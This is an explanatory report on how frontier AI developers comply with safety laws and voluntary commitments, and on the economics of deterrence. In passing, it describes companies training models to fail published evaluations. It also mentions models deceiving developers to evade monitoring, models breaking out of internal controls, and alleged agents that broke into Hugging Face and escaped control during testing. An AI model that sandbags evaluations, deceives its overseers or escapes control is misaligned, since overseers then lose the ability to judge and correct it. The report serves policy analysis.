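# What makes AI developers follow safety rules they did not write

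## What does it mean to follow a safety rule someone else wrote?

An external safety rule is a safety requirement whose content or binding force comes from outside the organisation that has to follow it. Airlines, drug makers and chemical plants have worked under such rules for generations, but until 2025 frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, largely decided for themselves which dangers to test for and how to respond to the results. Several published their decisions as safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will test its models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do about the risks it finds. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since turned parts of that practice into law.

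Whether these laws make anyone safer depends on what the companies do next, and the word "compliance" covers several quite different kinds of conduct.

### Five responses to one rule

Suppose a legislature passes a one-sentence law requiring developers to test every model for cyberattack ability before release. Lawmakers want developers to find out, while there is still time to act, whether a model can break into computer systems.

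A company genuinely complies with a safety rule when it changes its conduct to serve the rule's purpose, even when nobody is looking. Under a testing rule, for example, it gives skilled testers the version that customers will get, the tools a real attacker would have, and enough weeks to use them. If the results are bad, it holds back the release. It does the same for a minor update that no regulator would ask about.

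In ritual compliance, a company creates the documents, jobs and procedures that a rule requires but works much as it did before. For example, it might appoint a head of cyber evaluation, write a forty-page protocol, run a standard set of exercises on every model and file the scores. But management set the launch date before testing began, and no score has ever changed one. Nobody has lied, and many of the staff may believe that this is compliance.

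Gaming is meeting the measured requirement in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a company might test an early, weaker version of the model, withhold software the model would need to succeed, train the model to fail the published exercises, or label a new model an "update" so that the law does not apply. A gamer cares a great deal about the score, which hardly matters to a ritual complier. If the regulator changes the test, the gamer will adapt to the new one, while the ritual complier will produce a new protocol.

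A company that resists a rule does so openly, by refusing to test, asking a court to strike the law down, or lobbying to weaken it. A company can lobby against a law while scrupulously obeying it, so political opposition is weak evidence about whether it complies.

A company may also want to comply but be unable to, perhaps because it lacks the staff or because nobody has invented a test that reliably shows what the model can do. From outside, this can look just like ritual or gaming, since all three produce a thin report with a reassuring number. But inability needs a different remedy, because a fine may push a reluctant company to run a good test but can't help when no good test exists.

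Real companies often show several of these at once. For example, the security team may follow a rule sincerely while the legal department challenges it in court. A law's compliance rate can also overstate its effect, since a company that tested all its models before the law passed will comply fully without changing anything. This problem already arises in AI. California's lawmakers included in their 2025 statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use of safety frameworks as an industry practice.

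### The rules as of December 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts four laws that govern frontier developers: three American state statutes and the EU AI Act. Only the Californian and European laws are in force so far. Companies have also made three rounds of voluntary promises to governments.

| Regime | Who wrote it | Whom it covers | What it demands | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
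|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | State legislature, after an expert report | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public safety framework that the company must obey; a report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
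| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State legislature, closely following California | Same as California | Same, but with a framework "in detail" and incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General, beside a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | State legislature, closely following California | Same as California | Same as California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly outside audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
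| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | EU legislators wrote the Act; independent experts drafted the Code | Developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, with exceptions both ways | Assessing and reducing severe risks, testing, security, incident reports; the Code spells out how | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
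| White House commitments (2023) | Biden administration and the companies | Seven companies at first, more later | Testing before release, security for unreleased models, public reporting | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | British and South Korean governments and the companies | Sixteen companies at first | A published framework with risk thresholds | Nobody | None |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Governments and companies, at a French-hosted meeting | Nine or ten companies | Disclosure of known risks, shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing | Nobody | None |

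The operation counts measure how much arithmetic goes into training a model, and lawmakers use them as a rough stand-in for how capable the model will be.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, was the state's second attempt at such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a working group of experts, whose report SB 53 was meant to implement. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". The California Legislature lists three outside groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

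SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risks of using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic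 risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* records that Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's law and that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. That version set its scope by the cost of computing, but according to the National Law Review, lawmakers had already agreed to use a revenue threshold instead, lower the penalties and create the new oversight office. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York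 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It copies most of SB 53 word for word. One of the few differences is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

The new element in Illinois's AI safety law is an annual audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send that copy to the state. METR points out that the audit is procedural. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, but is not asked to assess whether the models are safe.

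The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can show that they have done so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must prove its compliance with the Act by other adequate means. Signatories send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model before it goes on the European market, but they need to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Europe's regulator therefore receives more information than California's, though the European public may well see less than the public in California. The Code also sets shorter deadlines than California for reporting incidents, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, including theft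 of model weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover can be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million. California can recover at most $1 million for one violation, though violations can add up. These maximums are also a poor guide to what a regulator will actually impose.

The voluntary promises carry no penalties. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI told the White House that they would test their models before release, partly through outside experts, guard unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further on paper. Signatories, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish a framework, to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if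 they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Companies have a mixed record of keeping these promises.

In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, most of which have not been written yet. Developers also promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The published lists of signatories differ because the call stayed open to new signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026),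 from the following day, names nine governments, adding Britain and Japan, and nine companies, without Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists.

### Is there a federal rule?

The United States has no comparable federal safety statute, and no act of Congress overrides the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

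Congress could override state AI laws, and members have drafted bills to do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported on a Senate draft from September that would also displace state AI laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither has passed. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue under the Congress that sits from January 2027 and treats a federal standard as only a possibility. If one passed, SB 53 would give way at once, because its closing provisions make it inapplicable wherever federal law preempts it.

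### An outside duty with inside content

The three state laws are unusual in that they legally bind developers to rules the developers largely write themselves. California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the Attorney General can sue a company that "fails to comply with its own" framework. The legislature listed the subjects a framework must cover, but the company decides nearly everything else, including which tests to run, what result counts as dangerous, and what to do after such a result.

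SB 53 contains no rule like the invented cyberattack one, but a company might write in its own framework that outside testers will spend four weeks on every model before release. Cutting the four weeks to two could then cost it up to $1 million. A rival might write only that it assesses cyber risk as appropriate. It has also published a framework, but one that would be hard to violate. Because precise commitments create liability, a careful lawyer will see a reason to keep them vague. New York's demand for detail pushes the other way, though how hard it pushes will depend on what the new office and the courts accept as detailed.

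SB 53 also lets a company change its safety framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this arrangement, in which the state lets companies design their own risk practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. It argues that early rules may entrench bad policy, late ones may leave the public exposed, and the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) similarly argues that regulation should begin with compulsory disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. This seems persuasive about test methods, which go out of date within months, but less so about thresholds. The state laws also let the developer decide how large a risk of mass casualties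 is acceptable, which is only partly a technical question.

Outsiders wrote much more of the content in the European regime than in any other. Its Code names four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation) and sets a minimum level of security. It also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before a release, and generally expects each new model to have independent external evaluators. No other existing regime comes as close to the invented rule. But the signatory still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and must justify that decision to the AI Office.

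Illinois ranks next because its legislature added a full audit procedure to the Californian model. New York follows, and could overtake Illinois if its office uses its power to make rules. California comes after both. The three are close because in each, the company writes the substance of the rules.

The promises rank lowest, though their order is debatable. Seoul probably comes first among them because it commits companies to something definite, thresholds and a duty to stop, even if each company fills in the numbers. The White House list is more general. Paris is the vaguest on outside testing. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep that promise without changing anything it does.

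## How well have AI developers kept outside rules and promises so far?

The White House commitments are the oldest of the promises and the most carefully checked. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024. Their results describe a period before any of the four frontier AI laws applied and do not cover models released after 2024.

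### The White House commitments

The eight commitments covered testing, security and public reporting, along with other measures such as rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Several were too vague to score as written. For instance, companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and specified what evidence would earn a yes. This gave them 480 pairs of company and indicator to score. They counted only material that the company itself had published, so leaks and news reports did not affect the scores.

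Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement over yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the wording of the commitments. If two careful readers can't agree on what a promise requires, a company can easily believe it has kept that promise.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed more than fifteen months before it.

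A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had taken the action. The company may have done nothing, or it may have acted without disclosing it, which it was entitled to do because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Which explanation is more likely depends on the commitment.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging about 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its company scores.) Companies can reasonably publish little here, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief, and some signatories barely develop models and so have little to protect. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published adequate evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed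 more.

The next-lowest score that Wang and colleagues discuss, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and eight companies got zero. These zeros are much better evidence of inaction than the ones for security, because a company that offers such rewards needs outsiders to know about them and is unlikely to keep them secret.

High scores also need careful reading. The highest, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made audio and images, but half of the companies got credit because they made no models that generate audio or images. The eight that did averaged 84%. All sixteen companies also earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven earned the point for a forum that actually shares information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that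 gave the government access to their models. Joining without sharing is consistent with ritual compliance, although some companies may have shared information privately.

The seven companies that signed the commitments first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign early, and signing itself may have had little effect on what they did.

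Newer scorecards measure different things, so they can't update these numbers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which they think may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated companies' safety practices more broadly and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

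### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the deadline did not test them. Meta published its own shortly before the summit. xAI met the deadline only in form, with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. By May it had also missed its own deadline for a final version, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. xAI published the fuller text in August, six months after the summit.

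Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks companies' AI safety policies, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short of some part of the promise. Signatories had promised frameworks with specific contents, such as risk thresholds and a duty to stop, so a company like Meta could have a framework and still fall short.

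By December 2025 four more companies had joined, making twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists who had published what, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements each framework contained. Put together, they give this picture:

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
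| Framework without at least one of those elements | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks in general | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, and six had published one with all the main parts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, but neither had France's Mistral or the American company Inflection. Some of these gaps may matter little, since a company far from the frontier is unlikely to build a model that crosses anyone's threshold. But the companies could have made that argument when they signed, and they promised a framework anyway.

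The top row has also weakened since. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that four of the six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### Releases that ran ahead of the rules

In two cases from 2025 and 2026, companies that had published a safety framework released a model that seemed to violate it. Gallagher describes both in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The account comes from the Midas Project, which accused the companies, so it gives the accuser's side, though it includes the companies' replies.

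xAI's August 2025 framework contained an unusually definite rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

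On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems, but published no new safety evaluations with the release. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed itself to new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance", and this one seems to qualify. Asked about the missing evaluations, a Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it, and later added that Google had carried out further evaluations before launch.

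Google did publish a model card, the report that developers issue on a model's abilities and risks, when it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If that is right, the public had access to a frontier model for seven days before any report on it appeared. Google may still have kept its promise, which was to evaluate the model, but outsiders could not tell because they could see only what Google published.

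Both companies defended themselves by interpreting the rule more narrowly than its wording suggested. OpenAI did the same in February 2026, when critics accused it of breaking SB 53.

### The first dispute under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's law took effect. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The model had passed the warning threshold on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model could automate serious cyberattacks but could not rule that out, so it chose the cautious classification.

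OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing each dangerous capability, its risk and the safeguards it requires. One entry for High cyber capability requires misalignment safeguards of a "High standard" for any "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment safeguards protect against the model itself, for example if it tries to deceive staff or sabotage their research. The entry covers use inside OpenAI, although press coverage mostly discussed the public release. The worry is that a model skilled at hacking could break out of the controls on the company's own computers.

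The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI had in effect already answered this in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant the safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction). OpenAI promised to make this clearer in future versions.

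The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risk. The neighbouring column, which lists the safeguards, has no such condition. OpenAI's best argument is that the two columns belong together. The safeguards exist to deal with the risk beside them, and if that risk arises only in an autonomous model, they serve little purpose in any other. This argument has some merit, but the framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with that capability is High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity entry would add little to that one, so the critics' reading seems to fit the text better.

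The choice between the readings matters because OpenAI openly described the limits of its safeguards. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and it wrote in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require. On the broad reading, that statement comes close to admitting a breach.

On the narrow reading, OpenAI's compliance depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no good test for that. It acknowledged that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" and had relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well a model carries out command-line tasks. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that OpenAI had found no such autonomy using these substitutes and the judgement of internal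 experts. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that even the narrow reading doesn't excuse OpenAI. The company had treated cyber capability as present because it couldn't rule it out, but it did the opposite with autonomy. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI could reply that its framework set no measurable threshold for autonomy, and so didn't say what to do in doubtful cases. That may be a correct reading of the framework, but it means the safeguard depends on a test nobody has built.

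Several other critics, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, found the wording clear, though Encode was among the groups behind SB 53 and has a stake in seeing it enforced. The Midas Project also argued that if the framework really was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. This would have been easy, because SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework at will as long as it publishes the change. OpenAI could have removed the basis for the allegation by writing the autonomy condition into the safeguards column in January.

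Anthropic had taken more care over its legal exposure. According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 came into force, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. The legal document sorts risks into tiers but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. If the same argument arose over an Anthropic model, critics might struggle to find a written commitment that the company had broken.

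### What the attorney general did

Only the attorney general's office can enforce SB 53. In February 2026 it told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has not announced any finding about GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November 2026, after agents that the company was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The complaint partly overlaps with the February dispute because it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". And because California's unfair-competition law covers business practices that other statutes forbid, a breach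 of SB 53 could in principle be part of the case. But nobody outside the office knows whether it thinks OpenAI broke SB 53 in February, and no court has ruled on how to read an ambiguous framework.

### What public documents leave out

A count of alleged breaches partly measures how candid developers are. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began with a paragraph that OpenAI chose to publish, and the Midas Project would have had far less evidence if OpenAI had left out the note and the remarks about its monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI did break the law, but he concedes that the law in effect punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest about missing them. Outsiders could see that xAI had broken its threshold because xAI had set a number and published the score, while the eight Seoul signatories without a framework have no threshold to break.

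The attorney general's complaint against OpenAI suggests how much outsiders can miss. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. No court has ruled on these allegations, but an outsider who scored OpenAI on its published assurances would have given it credit for the practices now in dispute.

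Evaluators' judgement is even harder to check. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed a threshold could force a ruinous delay. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. He may be right, but readers of a report might not be able to tell whether its evaluators had given in to the pressure.

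There is also no comparison group. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done in 2023 and 2024 if it hadn't signed the White House commitments, so its 83% score could reflect a great deal of change or none. As a modest remedy for future promises, Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory report after six months on what it did to keep each promise and whether it would have done the same without signing.

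## Do inspections and fines make firms comply?

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, and the European Union can fine one that neglects severe risks. Economists have a simple theory of when such threats work, and they can test it against the records of tax offices, environmental agencies and safety inspectors.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an economic choice. In the simplest version of his theory, a firm breaks a rule when

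*g* > *p* × *F*

where *g* is what the firm gains by breaking the rule, *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalise it, and *F* is the size of the penalty. Deterrence is the compliance that comes from this calculation. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine should deter a firm about as well as a certain fine of $100. Since a bigger fine costs the state very little and more inspectors cost a lot, the formula seems to favour rare but heavy punishment.

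Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue promises four weeks of outside testing in its safety framework, then skips the testing and gains $50 million by releasing its model early. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Even if the attorney general were certain to sue and win, the company would come out $49 million ahead after a single violation. The state would have to prove more than fifty separate violations to leave it with a loss.

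In Europe the maximum fine for the same company is 3% of turnover, or $900 million. A chance of punishment above about one in eighteen ($50 million divided by $900 million) should be enough to deter the company.

That result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the AI Office usually imposed a tenth of the maximum fine, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 56% to deter the company. $50 million is less than a day's turnover for this company, so a lead of several weeks over a rival could be worth far more. If that lead were worth $1 billion, even the certainty of the maximum European fine would not deter the company.

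Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to hide. Hiding some income pays whenever the chance of an audit, multiplied by the penalty rate on hidden income, is lower than the tax rate. For example, if the tax rate is 20% and a caught evader pays 40% on hidden income instead, hiding some pays as long as the chance of an audit is below one half. An AI developer can also partly evade safety rules, by shortening its tests instead of skipping them.

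### What the formula leaves out

In Allingham and Sandmo's model, taxpayers know the audit rate and the penalty exactly. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* that these taxpayers would therefore learn nothing from an audit, so it shouldn't change what they do next year. Real firms have to guess how likely an inspection is, and they revise the guess after seeing what happens to them and their neighbours. AI developers' guesses are especially rough because regulators have hardly begun to enforce the laws.

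The formula also treats a company as one person. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company whose shareholders set the manager's pay to maximise profit after fines. If misconduct is still profitable, the best contract for shareholders can reward the manager for it. When the state raises the fine, shareholders can change the contract to undo some or all of the effect. Fining the manager personally may not solve the problem, because the company can give the manager more shares or pay the fine through insurance or indemnity.

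Admati and colleagues also find that discounts for companies that report themselves can backfire, because they lower the expected penalty for misconduct. Their model is theoretical and assumes weak deterrence, so it shows how fines can fail but not how often they do. The assumption is plausible, since they cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever detected. If the developer in the example had the same one-in-three chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to deter it.

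Limited liability weakens deterrence further. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a fine large enough to match the harm from a catastrophe may be impossible to collect. A company can reimburse a manager who is fined, but it can't give back time spent in prison. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, which don't include prison.

Some firms comply because their managers think they should, and others break rules they don't understand or can't meet. Neither group is doing Becker's calculation, so we need evidence to know how much of firms' behavior it explains.

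### What companies do after a tax audit

Tax records are useful because companies file every year, including years when nobody audits them. *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman, 2012) estimates that American public companies paid nearly two percentage points more of their profits in tax when the probability of an audit by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, was 37% rather than 19%. The formula predicts this increase, but the IRS does not set audit rates at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of it.

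An actual audit can have the opposite effect. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) used IRS data and financial statements to follow corporations after an audit. The corporations gradually became more aggressive about reducing their taxes for a few years, then pulled back sharply.

DeBacker and colleagues think companies were updating their estimates of the audit risk. A company that has just been audited may not expect another audit soon. Each year without one gives it more reason to think the IRS doesn't suspect it, until enough time has passed that a new audit seems due. Aggressive tax planning is often legal, so this isn't quite a study of lawbreaking. But its finding is more consistent with that of Hoopes and colleagues than it first appears, because in both studies companies respond to the audit they expect, and a past audit can lower that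 expectation.

The quality of the audit may matter too. Beer and colleagues compared self-employed Americans who were audited with similar people who weren't. When an examiner met taxpayers in person soon after they filed, the tax they reported rose by an average of 42% over the next two years. When the IRS audited taxpayers by post soon after they filed, reported tax fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second.

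A superficial check may teach people how little the authority can see, though the evidence is mixed. In an earlier survey, most people who had been through a postal audit said they had never been audited. But postal audits that began later, after the taxpayer had filed the next return, raised reported tax by 26%, and Beer and colleagues don't have a good explanation for the difference. These taxpayers were also individuals, who may react differently from a corporation with a tax department. This tentatively suggests that a cursory inspection of an AI developer could be worse than none, if it convinces the developer that inspectors will miss the things that matter.

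### One paper mill's fine

Companies also watch what happens to other companies. In *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed studies of pollution control, mostly American. They found consistent evidence that inspections and penalties reduced later violations, both at the targeted firm and at others, and also reduced pollution.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Every month the mills had to report how much of two common pollutants they released into rivers. The paper tracks how these reports changed after a regulator fined a mill in the same state.

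One additional fine lowered the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this came from a change in the regulator's reputation, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. In the second year the effect on reputation fell to about 27%, so a regulator has to keep fining mills to stay credible.

In an average month, only a little over 2% of the mills were in violation, so the two-thirds drop after a typical fine would bring the rate to somewhat under 1%. Fines were also rare, and only eight of the 23 regulatory authorities in the study imposed any for these pollutants. Mills might have learned much less from a fine in a state where fines were already routine.

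The size of the fine mattered less than whether there was one. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes similar evidence from earlier research on hazardous waste. After a rule change raised the maximum penalties ten- to twentyfold, the probability of a violation fell by only about 15%. Raising the legal maximum may do little if firms doubt they will be fined that much.

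Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine. But inspections also helped to keep the monthly reports truthful and to gather evidence for penalties, so these results don't show that regulators could have done without them.

Shimshack and Ward had to rely on what the mills reported about themselves, so their figures would look the same whether fines led mills to pollute less or to hide violations. Mills that normally under-reported would be expected to report more pollution while an inspector was present, but Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference. However, inspectors had to speak to the mill's management before they started, so a mill could in principle have cleaned up for the visit. The strongest reason to trust the reports is probably that employees who falsified them could go to prison.

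Interviews and surveys suggest that fear of being fined only partly explains these effects. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, whose research Shimshack describes, surveyed 233 firms in eight industries. They found that 89% could recall a penalty against another firm, and 63% had taken some environmental action after hearing of one. Managers often couldn't remember how large the penalty was. For many of them, hearing about it seems to have reminded them to check their own plant or reassured them that competitors who cheated would be punished.

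Frontier developers resemble the paper mills in that there are few of them, they have large legal departments, and they follow each other's disputes closely. News of a first fine under SB 53 would reach every company the law covers within a day, and would probably lead several of them to reread their own frameworks, which would be useful. But a successful case can only show developers that *p* is higher than they thought. It can't raise *F* above $1 million per violation, so if a violation gains a developer $50 million, the expected fine is smaller than the gain at any value of *p*.

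The mills' regulators could also compare a monthly figure for each pollutant with a legal limit. No AI regulator has anything similar, so a developer might not learn from a rival's fine which of its own practices are illegal.

### Do safety inspections prevent injuries?

Some workplace safety inspections are assigned partly by lottery, which is rare in this field. Regulators usually inspect the firms they are worried about, so inspected firms look worse than others even if inspections help. Choosing firms by lottery avoids this bias.

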